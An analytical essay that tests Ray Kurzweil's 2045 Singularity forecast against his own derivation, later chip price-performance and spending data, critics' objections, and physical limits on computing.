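# Is Kurzweil's Singularity date of 2045 too optimistic?

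## What Kurzweil predicts and how he arrived at 2045

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who has worked in artificial intelligence for more than sixty years. He developed early systems for recognising text and speech and for synthesising music, holds the US National Medal of Technology, and by 2024 was a principal researcher at Google. He is more widely known for two forecasts. He predicts that by 2029 computers will reach human-level AI, which would match people across the range of intellectual work. He also predicts that in 2045 humanity will reach what he calls the Singularity, when machine intelligence will cause a profound and disruptive change in human capability.

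Kurzweil published the 2029 date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He added the 2045 date, with a short calculation for it, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He has changed neither date since, and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) restates both. "I'm sticking with that prediction," he said of 2045 in a radio interview that June, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He gave 2045 again in a talk in October 2025, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). He still held to both dates on 24 September 2026, when the Hungarian news site itmania.hu covered his forecast in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* ("human intelligence may grow a millionfold by 2045, says a noted futurist").

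The word "singularity", in this sense, apparently arose in conversations between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann (Quiggin, 2026, *The Singularity has been postponed*). The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised it in the 1980s and 1990s. Vinge expected the event sooner than Kurzweil does. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to that window in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

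In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as when a divisor reaches zero. In physics, it is the infinitely dense centre of a black hole. Kurzweil uses the word as a metaphor and says that no rate of change will become infinite. An observer outside a black hole cannot see past its event horizon, the boundary from which no light escapes, and Kurzweil thinks people with unaided brains will have similar trouble foreseeing what comes after the 2040s.

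### Exponential growth and the units Kurzweil uses

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. Kurzweil applies this idea mainly to the price-performance of computing, the computing speed that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum of money buys. He measures speed in calculations per second (cps), roughly comparable to operations per second on a modern chip.

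Suppose that $1,000 buys a billion calculations per second, about what Kurzweil credited to a personal computer in 2005, and that this amount doubles every year. After ten years, the same money buys 1,024 billion, about a thousand times as much. The gain is about a millionfold after twenty years and a billionfold after thirty, as Kurzweil (2005) also calculates in *A singularity q + a*.

People find exponential growth hard to grasp intuitively, and Kurzweil thinks experts do too. He tells a parable about a man who watches lily pads on his lake for months, sees them cover less than one per cent of the water, and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, the pads cover the whole lake and the fish are dead. Kurzweil thinks most forecasters make the same mistake as the lake owner when they assume that progress will continue at the pace of the last few years.

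Kurzweil argues that information technologies will keep improving exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He charts the price-performance of computing through five kinds of hardware (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits) and argues that whenever one kind approached its limits, another took over. He told Ira Flatow, the host of Science Friday, that he had used this one chart for most of his predictions.

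The second part of the law, according to Kurzweil, is that the doubling time itself gets shorter. He argues that as computing becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more money and researchers, which speeds up growth. As evidence, he cites the industry's expansion from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars of yearly revenue by 2005. The arithmetic below does not produce 2045 if the doubling time is constant.

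### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil starts by estimating the computing power of one human brain. Nobody can measure this directly, so he takes the computing power needed for brain regions that engineers have imitated in software and scales it up to the whole brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the first estimate of the brain's computing power. He estimated that the image-processing part of the retina detects edges and motion about ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about a hundred instructions to reproduce each detection, or a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this tissue, so it would need roughly 10¹⁴ calculations per second (cps). Lloyd Watts, who models the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ cps. The regions involved contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons,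 which again gives about 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. A simulation at the University of Texas used 10⁸ cps to imitate 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. At that rate, the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would take 10¹⁵ cps.

Kurzweil rounds the result up to 10¹⁶ cps, to be cautious, as his figure for doing what a brain does without copying it cell by cell. He allows a thousand times more, 10¹⁹ cps, for reproducing a particular person's mind at the level of single neurons. The three estimates behind the first figure agree to within a factor of ten, which he takes as support. That support is weaker than it looks, because all three start from sight, hearing or movement rather than reasoning or language.

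He has a good answer to anyone who doubts the figure, though. Under exponential growth a large error in the brain estimate becomes a modest error in the date. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher, Kurzweil calculates, the Singularity would come only about eight years later; a millionfold error would cost fifteen years and a billionfold error twenty-one. (A thousandfold is ten doublings, so at one doubling a year it would cost ten years. He gets eight because he expects the doubling time to shrink.)

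The rest of the derivation takes less than a page:

1. One brain runs at 10¹⁶ cps and there are about 10¹⁰ people, rounding up to ten billion. All human brains together therefore run at 10²⁶ cps.
2. In the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps, the equivalent of ten brains.
3. By 2030 the world will spend about $10¹² (a trillion dollars) a year on computing, up from something over $10¹¹ in 2005. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so the computing power that industry produces in a year will be 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps. That equals all human brains.
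4. By the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps. With spending still at a trillion dollars, a year's production comes to 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ cps.
5. Dividing 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ gives 10⁹. The machine intelligence that people create in that one year will be a billion times all the human intelligence of 2005.

Kurzweil's 2005 criterion for the Singularity is a "profound expansion of our intelligence". He says the third step does "not yet correspond" to one but the fifth does, so he sets the date at 2045.

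The billion in the sum is the number of $1,000 lots in a trillion dollars. So, on these figures, the criterion is met in the year when $1,000 buys computing power equal to that of all human brains combined.

The speed of the fourth step matters more. Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the computing that $1,000 buys must rise a billionfold, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps, which takes thirty doublings. If "early 2030s" means 2032, those doublings have to fit into thirteen years, averaging about five months each. Kurzweil put the doubling time in 2005 at about a year, so the date depends on price-performance improving more than twice as fast in the 2030s as it did when he wrote. In 2024 he put the current doubling time at about sixteen months. If price-performance doubled every year from 2032, the same calculation would give 2062.

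More money could close a small part of the seventeen-year gap. If the world spent ten trillion dollars a year instead of one, it would reach the threshold a little over three years earlier at one doubling a year, and about a year and a half earlier at Kurzweil's faster pace.

Kurzweil's numbers are also less precise than a date like 2045 suggests. He estimates that yearly production of computing in the early 2030s will be between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ cps. The range is this wide because he allows for a thousand times more computing per dollar if people use special-purpose chips and idle machines on the internet. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he writes that $1,000 of computing will exceed all human brains "by 2050". That wording includes the mid-2040s, but at a doubling every five months, computing grows by a factor of about three thousand in five years, so 2045 is better read as an approximate date.

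### Two different events with the same date

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil defines the Singularity differently, as the event in which people merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power of their brains. He predicts that very small machines (nanotechnology) will link the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to "virtual neurons in the cloud", meaning computers in remote data centres. He expects these links to begin in the 2030s, when the non-biological part of a person's mind will already have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. He expects that factor to reach many millions by 2045. In the introduction, he refers readers to his 2005 book for the date itself.

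Before 2024, Kurzweil had already described the Singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* as the culmination of a merger between people and their technology. But he calculated the 2045 date from the price of computing, a yearly budget and an estimate of the brain's computing capacity, none of which involves linking brains to machines.

The 2005 criterion is a total for the world, while the 2024 criterion is about what individual people can do with their own minds. An analyst with good sales figures and chip specifications could estimate the computing side of the 2005 criterion without asking whether anyone had an implant.

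The newer criterion requires less computing power than the 2005 one. Extending a 10¹⁶ cps brain a millionfold takes 10²² cps. Doing so for all ten billion people would take 10³² cps, a thousandth of what the 2005 criterion requires industry to produce in a single year. Doing so for a thousand volunteers would take 10²⁵ cps, less than all human brains together have now. The difficulty is building a safe device that lets a brain use all that hardware as part of its own thinking.

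Either event could happen without the other. Data centres might hold a billion times humanity's computing power in 2045 while people still use them through screens. Or a small group might have working links to the cloud while the world's total computing power is still far below 10³⁵ cps. Someone who calls 2045 too optimistic because brain implants develop slowly is disputing only the second event, and rapid progress in AI does not by itself show that this event will happen by then.

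Kurzweil has also described the Singularity in other ways, which adds to the confusion. In his 2005 questions and answers, he placed it at the point where machines redesign themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. In *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, a BBC Science Focus interview after his 2024 book, he called it the point "where we no longer have control of AI", a far darker description than a merger. Vinge's window is for a different event, the creation of beings that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. That event is closer to what Kurzweil predicts for 2029 than to what he predicts for 2045, so comparing Vinge's 2030 with Kurzweil's 2045 overstates their disagreement.

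Kurzweil has mostly used the 2024 criterion in his recent statements. He told Flatow that 2045 means people will be able to extend their thinking into the cloud, and at MIT he spoke of a millionfold expansion of intelligence "once we have fully merged with AI".

### Gaps in the derivation

AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts about artificial intelligence, reconstructed Kurzweil's 2005 calculation line by line in its *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found several steps that do not follow from the ones before them.

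Kurzweil's threshold for a profound disruption is a billion times all human intelligence, but no argument supports using that number to estimate when the disruption will happen. By his own figures, industry will be adding the equivalent of humanity's entire brainpower every year from the early 2030s, which seems likely to change human life substantially. AI Impacts allows that a billion might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should surely have happened.

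How much this matters depends on the pace of improvement. The table shows the year in which production would reach various multiples of the computing capacity of all human brains, based on Kurzweil's starting point (10¹⁷ cps for $1,000, which it places in 2032) and his assumption of constant spending of a trillion dollars a year.

| Computing power produced in a year, compared with all human brains | Doubling every five months, as the derivation implies | Doubling once a year |
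|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2032 | 2032 |
| A thousand times | 2036 | 2042 |
| A million times | 2041 | 2052 |
| A billion times | 2045 | 2062 |

The choice of threshold moves the date by three decades at one doubling a year, but it hardly matters at the faster pace, where every row falls within thirteen years. Someone who thinks a thousandfold increase would be disruptive enough could accept the slower pace and still expect the event before 2045.

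AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares a flow with a stock. The 10³⁵ cps is the capacity of the machines built in one year, whereas the 10²⁶ cps is the capacity of all existing brains. A proper comparison would count every machine in use, but this would bring the date forward by less than two months. At the derivation's pace, price-performance would multiply nearly fivefold each year, so counting all earlier production adds only about a quarter to the total.

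Kurzweil also argues that machines will get more from each calculation than brains do, because they share skills instantly, remember accurately and always run at full capacity. AI Impacts replies that machines could have some advantages without having an advantage overall. The objection seems fair but not very damaging, because Kurzweil leaves these advantages out of his sum and counts only raw cps for both machines and brains.

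The most serious gap, however, is that a calculation per second is not a unit of intelligence. Ten thousand chips running a weather model perform an enormous number of calculations without understanding anything, so 10³⁵ cps becomes "intelligence" only if programs exist that think at least as well as people do on the same amount of computing. Even then, a billion times the computing would not necessarily give a billion times the intelligence in any sense that would transform human life.

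Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient". His plan for the software was to reverse-engineer the brain by working out how each region operates and imitating its method. In 2005 researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He observed that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain-scan databases were both doubling every year, and concluded that effective models of human intelligence would exist by the mid-2020s. He therefore expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil treats a pass as the sign of human-level AI.

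AI Impacts objects that the argument shows software progress to be fast "in some sense" without measuring it in years or comparing it with hardware progress. Kurzweil does give a date, the mid-2020s, but the growth rates he offers for it are for instruments and data. If a scanner's resolution doubles each year, that does not show how many more doublings researchers need before they understand what they see. The hardware part of his case has a starting value, a growth rate and a target, each of which a critic can check. For software, he gives only the growth rates of instruments and data, with no starting value or target.

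### The premises that the date needs

The derivation and the two criteria together rest on five premises of different kinds. The 2005 criterion can be met even if the last premise is false.

1. Computing must keep getting cheaper, and at an increasing rate. For the 2005 criterion, $1,000 has to buy a billion times more in the mid-2040s than in the early 2030s.

2. No physical barrier may stop the trend first. Kurzweil accepts that integrated circuits will reach their limits and expects three-dimensional molecular circuits to replace them. He also argues that the laws of physics would permit a one-kilogram computer to run at 10⁴² cps without producing much heat, far above anything the date requires.

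3. Software must keep up with hardware, so that by about 2029 machines can do the intellectual work of people. Without this the 10³⁵ cps is a statistic about electronics.

4. Human-level AI must set off a self-improvement feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Kurzweil relies on it to answer an obvious objection, that human engineers cannot go on innovating ever faster. His answer is that after 2029 the engineers will increasingly be machines. The feedback is also the most natural reason to expect doubling times of a few months in the 2030s, which ties this premise closely to the first.

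5. Brains and machines must merge. The 2024 criterion requires devices that connect the neocortex to outside computers, work safely inside a living head, and reach ordinary people within about sixteen years of the arrival of human-level AI. Cheaper computing might help researchers to design such devices, but somebody would still have to test them in patients.

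## Does computing get cheaper as fast as the date requires?

The 2005 criterion requires $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. When Kurzweil wrote, the chip industry's plans ran only to 2018. For later years he extended a historical trend, so the date depends on whether the trend has the shape he gave it and whether it has held since.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil presents the law of accelerating returns as a rule about every evolutionary process, and he counts technology as one. One of his examples is computer design. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2005 they were using workstations that worked out many of the design details automatically. Because each generation of computers helps engineers design the next, he argues, improvements multiply rather than add, and growth is exponential.

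If price-performance doubles every T years, it multiplies by 2^(t/T) in t years. This gives a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis is a tenfold increase. Kurzweil makes the stronger claim that T itself shrinks, based on a plot of forty-nine machines from the twentieth century. The line bends upwards because price-performance took three years to double at the start of the century, two years in the middle and about one year by 2005. He calls this a "gentle but unmistakable" second level of exponential growth.

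The 2045 date depends on this bend, even if it is gentle. In 2005 $1,000 bought about 10⁹ cps, so reaching 10²⁶ takes between 56 and 57 doublings. At a steady one doubling a year, there would be only forty by 2045, and $1,000 would buy 10²¹ cps, a hundred-thousandth of what the date requires. The number of doublings per year rose from a half to one in roughly fifty years. If the bend continues and that rate doubles again over the next fifty, price-performance will double about 53 times between 2005 and 2045. That is a few doublings short, but close enough for a forecast of this kind, so the mid-2040s are a reasonable estimate if the stronger law is true. The same calculation gives a doubling time of a little over nine months in 2024, which we can compare with the actual figure.

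The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that growth of this sort becomes absurd if taken literally. He cites Kurzweil's account of general technological progress, in which one doubling takes fourteen years, the next seven, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 years, so progress would become infinite on a particular date, and Kurzweil says he does not expect that. The objection does not apply to the price of computing, where the doubling time halves about once in fifty years rather than at every doubling. Growth of that kind is very fast but always finite.

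The economist John Quiggin objected in 2005 that Kurzweil applies the law too widely. Quiggin could download shelves of books in minutes, but his review copy of *The Singularity Is Near* took six weeks to arrive by surface mail, as it would have in his great-grandfather's time. Americans were spending more time in their cars to shop and get to work than a generation earlier. He also thought biotechnology had produced nothing in decades to compare with penicillin or the contraceptive pill. His objection matters little for the 2005 criterion, which requires progress only in computing. It matters more for the 2024 criterion, because a device that joins a brain to the cloud is partly a medical product, and progress in computer chips is weak evidence of how quickly medical products improve.

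### S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that every particular technology follows an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a limit. He gives the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiplied exponentially until they reached the limits of what the land could support. But he argues that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, so that a series of S-curves, each steeper and higher than the last, adds up to continuing exponential growth. The new technology usually already exists in some small market. Around 1960, when engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further, transistors were already selling well in portable radios.

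The best-known critic of this answer is Theodore Modis, a physicist who has advised the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* since 1991. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), much of the data on long-term change in *The Singularity Is Near* came from his early research, and his dispute with Kurzweil is almost entirely about whether human progress is an exponential or the middle of an S-curve. Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that all natural growth that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve, and that once the curve begins to bend away from the exponential, only about a tenfold increase remains.

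The tenfold figure follows from the logistic function, the standard S-curve. At any moment, the percentage by which the logistic has fallen below the matching exponential equals the percentage of its limit that it has reached. So when an observer detects a shortfall of ten per cent, the process has reached ten per cent of its limit and can still grow tenfold.

The bend is hard to locate. When a process has reached one per cent of its limit, it is only one per cent below the exponential, and nobody could detect that gap in data as noisy as computer prices. If the bend for computing had come in 2005, a tenfold gain would have remained, but by Kurzweil's reckoning price-performance has since risen 11,200-fold. Quiggin reported in 2005 that the industry's plans would yield perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power, and engineers have gone well past that too. Modis is surely right that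 some limit exists, but he does not show where it is.

Modis (2011) agrees that S-curves follow one another, but with periods of slow growth in between, so he expected no runaway exponential before the middle of the century. Kurzweil's forecast leaves no time for such a pause. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to reach the end of their S-curve before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to succeed them. In 2026 AI companies still buy silicon integrated circuits. These chips have improved well beyond what many people thought possible, but the molecular computing that was supposed to make the next curve steeper has not arrived.

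Modis has also tested the two shapes on the dates of major milestones in history. According to his *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and none appeared. It is hard to judge how much this matters, because choosing milestones is subjective and someone else might count smartphones or deep learning. Although Modis is a critic of Kurzweil, his own logistic trend puts the next milestone around 2033, surprisingly close to Kurzweil's date. He allows that it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

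### Where the one-year doubling time came from

Dan Luu, an engineer who followed the chip industry's roadmaps at the time, disputes the upward bend. He examined a chart on which Kurzweil had plotted points for silicon chips and one much older point, from before silicon, when progress was slower. The curve through them appears to be a cubic. The old point pulls the left end down, which makes the right end bend up, and Kurzweil then treated that bend as exponential. Luu's criticism does not apply to the chart of forty-nine machines, which has many points from before silicon. But his other argument, about why chips were improving so quickly around 2000, applies to any chart that ends around then.

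Moore's law is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace, which in the 1970s he put at two years. Kurzweil's doubling time of one year also depends on transistors getting faster. By the figures in his 2005 book, the price of a transistor was halving every 1.6 years, and transistors had become a thousand times faster in thirty years, doubling in speed roughly every three years. Together, these trends halved the cost of a given amount of switching every 1.1 years.

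The gain in speed depended on Dennard scaling, which the IBM engineer Robert Dennard described in 1974. When engineers shrank a transistor, they could lower its voltage and current in proportion. Its power use then fell by the same factor as its area, so a square millimetre of chip gave off no more heat even though it held more transistors and they switched faster. This stopped working in the mid-2000s. Engineers could not lower the voltage much further without current leaking through transistors that were meant to be off, and any further increase in speed made the chip hotter.

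Luu recalls that chip engineers expected this so widely that lecturers discussed it in undergraduate classes. The engineers also understood that progress had briefly looked faster than exponential because companies were racing to beat an industry roadmap based on Moore's law, which they could do for a few years but not for decades. Luu thinks Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve without considering the mechanism that produced it.

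Kurzweil reported that Intel's chips were running hotter and that the company was starting to put several processors on one chip instead of making a single processor faster. He regarded this as a solution, and for AI it largely was, because the graphics processors (GPUs) that now train AI systems do thousands of simple calculations at the same time. But it did not bring back the growth that had come from rising processor speed. Without that growth, Kurzweil's own figures give a doubling time of 1.6 years, close to what independent researchers now measure. The match may be partly luck, since designers have also found other ways to get more calculations out of a transistor.

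### What a dollar has bought since 2005

Computing has become cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil's 2005 book projected. In his 2024 book, he writes that one dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". That increase is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. The 2005 book projected one doubling a year, with the doubling time shrinking. Even without the shrinking, computing per dollar would have multiplied by about 260,000 in the same time, 23 times as much as he reports.

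Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has a separate series for AI chips. It divides the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. With only twelve quarters of data, Epoch gives a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years for the doubling time. Performance per dollar grew by only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips.

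The pace is nearly the same over a longer period. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, a doubling about every 21 months.

Part of the difference between sixteen months and twenty comes from which machines each series includes. Kurzweil plots the best price-performance achieved, while Epoch averages over what buyers chose. Google's TPU v6e chip offers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase at the end of 2025. Most of the money went to Nvidia, which charges a high margin, and Epoch prices Google's chips at roughly what Google pays to have them made. The best price-performance would improve faster than the average only if the gap between them widened, as it may have when demand for AI let Nvidia raise its prices.

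Number precision also affects the count. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, often 64 in scientific programs, while AI programs can use 16, 8 or even 4. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long, so a chart that counts all operations alike will show the move to shorter numbers as progress. Epoch removes this effect by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Kurzweil's chart runs from the 1930s to today's AI chips, so it has to compare machines that used many different formats.

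Neither series shows the doubling time shrinking. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed by LifeArchitect.ai in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that computing per dollar had risen 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is 56 doublings in about 85 years, or one every eighteen months on average. In 2005 he compared a computer he had used as a student in 1967 with his 2004 notebook and got 18.5 months, although he thought the figure would be lower if he allowed for the notebook's larger memory and better software. The one-year doubling time of around 2000 therefore looks like a fast stretch in a trend of about eighteen months. Computing has kept growing exponentially for longer than many critics expected, but its doubling time has not fallen to the nine months that the stronger law implies for 2024.

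The same shortfall appears in one of Kurzweil's dated forecasts. He expected an ordinary $1,000 computer to reach 10¹⁶ cps, his estimate for one human brain, by 2025. With special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet, he thought people could have that much for $1,000 "by around 2020". In 2020 Nvidia released the A100, a special-purpose chip for AI, which does about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI prices it at $12,000 in its sales data, so $1,000 bought about 2.6 × 10¹³ cps, nearly 400 times less than he forecast. Gaming cards did better per dollar, but by far less than a factor of 400. If the average AI chip continues to improve at Epoch's rate, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ cps around 2037.

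### From a 2026 chip to 10²⁶

A fair round figure for 2026 is 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's H100 at $26,000 in 2025. The chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so $1,000 buys roughly 4 × 10¹³. The newer GB300 does 2.33 times as much per dollar, or about 9 × 10¹³ for $1,000. The conversion is rough because Epoch rates some chips on shorter numbers. The average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 matched the GB300's performance per dollar almost exactly, and prices have improved a little since then.

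Going from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁶ cps is a trillionfold increase, which takes forty doublings. The table shows when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps at various constant doubling times.

| Doubling time | Source of the figure | Year in which $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 months | The pace needed from now on | 2045 |
| 12 months | Kurzweil's estimate in 2005 | 2066 |
| 16 months | Kurzweil's estimate in 2024 | 2079 |
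| 20 months | Epoch AI, for AI chips since 2023 | 2094 |
| 24 months | Moore's law for transistors | 2106 |

Epoch's range of 1.4 to 2.3 years gives dates from 2082 to 2118. All these dates hold only if no physical limit stops the trend first.

The choice of starting chip hardly matters. Using Google's TPU v6e instead of an average purchase, and counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones, would make the starting point about 4.5 times higher and gain less than four years at Epoch's pace.

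The earlier milestone in Kurzweil's derivation would also come late. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s. Reaching that level from 2026 requires ten doublings, which would take until about 2039 at his own current rate and until 2043 at Epoch's. Even if the very fast growth he expected for the 2030s then arrived in full, it would start most of a decade late.

### How much can extra spending make up?

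A defender of 2045 can reply that the criterion concerns the total computing power that industry produces in a year, which has grown much faster than price-performance because companies are spending so much more. Kurzweil expected spending to reach a trillion dollars a year by 2030, which implied growth of only about 10 per cent a year. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent nearly $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a sixteenfold rise in under three years. It also reports that capital spending on AI, which includes buildings and power supplies as well as chips, was approaching a trillion dollars a year in 2026. Spending on AI alone has therefore roughly reached the sum that Kurzweil expected for all computing in 2030.

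Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, through both higher spending and better chips. It also reports that the computing used to train the leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. This matches the pace Kurzweil's derivation requires, but the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, so most of that growth comes from larger budgets, not cheaper computing.

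Epoch's figures for spending and performance imply that companies bought about 1.5 × 10²² cps of AI chips in 2025, the equivalent of 1.5 million human brains by Kurzweil's estimate. The 2005 criterion is 10³⁵, about 43 doublings away. If the amount bought each year kept doubling every nine months, it would reach that level in 2057. Price-performance alone, with spending fixed at a trillion dollars, would take until 2094, 49 years after Kurzweil's date. On this reckoning, growth in spending removes 37 of those 49 years.

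If production grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys only 1.49 times as much as the year before, spending has to grow by about two-thirds every year. Starting from roughly $200 billion in 2025, annual spending would exceed the size of today's world economy before 2040 and be more than 20,000 times that size by 2057.

Signs of strain have already appeared at a much lower level. Epoch found that new computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, much faster than it is growing now. In June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Companies can borrow beyond that point, but lenders will want to see profits.

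An individual AI company's computing can grow faster than the world's total AI computing for a while, as the company takes a larger share. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI adds that once the leading companies use most of the world's AI computing, they can grow only as fast as the total, and that making the total grow faster than it does now would require dramatic economic changes.

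In a more realistic version of the reply, spending rises a long way and then levels off. Suppose the world eventually spends ten trillion dollars a year on AI chips, nearly a tenth of what it produces today. On the current trend, spending would reach that level around 2033. The next table shows when yearly production would then pass various multiples of the computing capacity of all human brains, assuming $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ cps in 2026.

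| Computing power produced in a year, compared with all human brains | Doubling every 16 months (Kurzweil, 2024) | Doubling every 20 months (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2035 | 2037 |
| A thousand times | 2048 | 2054 |
| A million times | 2061 | 2071 |
| A billion times (the 2005 criterion) | 2075 | 2088 |

Multiplying the budget by ten brings the final date forward by only four to six years. Spending has its greatest effect early on. It could bring production level with all human brains in the mid-2030s, only a few years later than Kurzweil predicted, although $1,000 would still buy far less computing than he expected. With the thousandfold threshold, these trends lead to a date around 2050 without assuming any acceleration.

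Another reply is that software is improving too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling five- to tenfold a year, and Our World in Data cautions in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) that hardware prices leave out such gains. This is good evidence that useful machine intelligence is getting cheaper much faster than chips are. But it does not help meet the 2005 criterion as Kurzweil wrote it, because he counted raw calculations and fixed the number that a brain performs. To include software gains, he would have to lower that number as programs became more efficient, and he would then need an independent way to measure how much computing a human mind is equivalent to.

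Kurzweil called 2045 "a conservative estimate" in Barcelona. The price of computing does not support that description, since even his own doubling time puts the date in the 2070s, assuming a budget of ten trillion dollars a year. For 2045 to hold, chips would have to start improving about three times as fast as they do now and keep that pace for two decades. If AI is supposed to produce that improvement, the forecast depends on what AI will do for chip design, and the long straight line on his chart is no longer evidence for it.

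## Physical and engineering limits on computing

AI may speed up chip design, but the chips will still have to obey the laws of physics, and somebody will have to build and power them. Kurzweil assumes that no physical barrier will stop computing from improving before the mid-2040s. Critics cite two kinds of barrier but often don't distinguish between them.

When Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005, he noted that transistors would be smaller than atoms within about fifteen years if they kept shrinking at the usual rate. This engineering limit applies to one kind of device, and engineers can sometimes avoid such limits by building another kind. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes a broader objection from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, that "there are many fundamental limits within the universe". A fundamental limit, such as the speed of light, applies to every possible machine.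 Such limits exist, but they affect the 2045 date only if computers could come close to them by then.

Engineering limits have a mixed record as predictions. The chip designer Igor Markov (2014) gives examples of both success and failure in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*. A standard rule of optics implied that chipmakers using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres could not print anything smaller than about 69 nanometres. They learned to distort the pattern in advance so that it came out right after blurring, and went on to print several generations of chips with smaller features. But processors ran at only 3 to 4 gigahertz at a stage when the industry had expected 10.

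### The Landauer limit

The fundamental limit that matters most for Kurzweil's date concerns heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, a unit of information that is either 0 or 1. The minimum is

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Markov reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

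Seth Lloyd argues in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that erasing information can produce heat. The laws of motion for individual particles never turn two different states into the same one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. Either the computer has only moved it to another part of itself, or it has gone into the random motion of molecules, which warms the surroundings.

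Ordinary chips constantly erase information. An AND gate, one of the basic circuits of a computer, takes in two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When the output is 0, nobody can tell which of the three other combinations went in, so the gate has lost information. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information, so it could in principle run without releasing heat.

Kurzweil measures computing in calculations per second, which does not specify how many bits each calculation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates about ten. An operation on two 8-bit numbers gives one 8-bit result, so it erases at least eight bits, and the note adds a couple for intermediate steps. An ordinary circuit erases far more. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) states that each gate can erase up to one bit per operation.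 A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has roughly a thousand gates. One bit per calculation is therefore a very generous assumption, and a thousand is closer to conventional design.

Present chips are far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, which draws up to 700 watts, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Forethought assumes shorter numbers and ten erased bits per operation, and still estimates that about a three-millionfold improvement in energy efficiency is possible.

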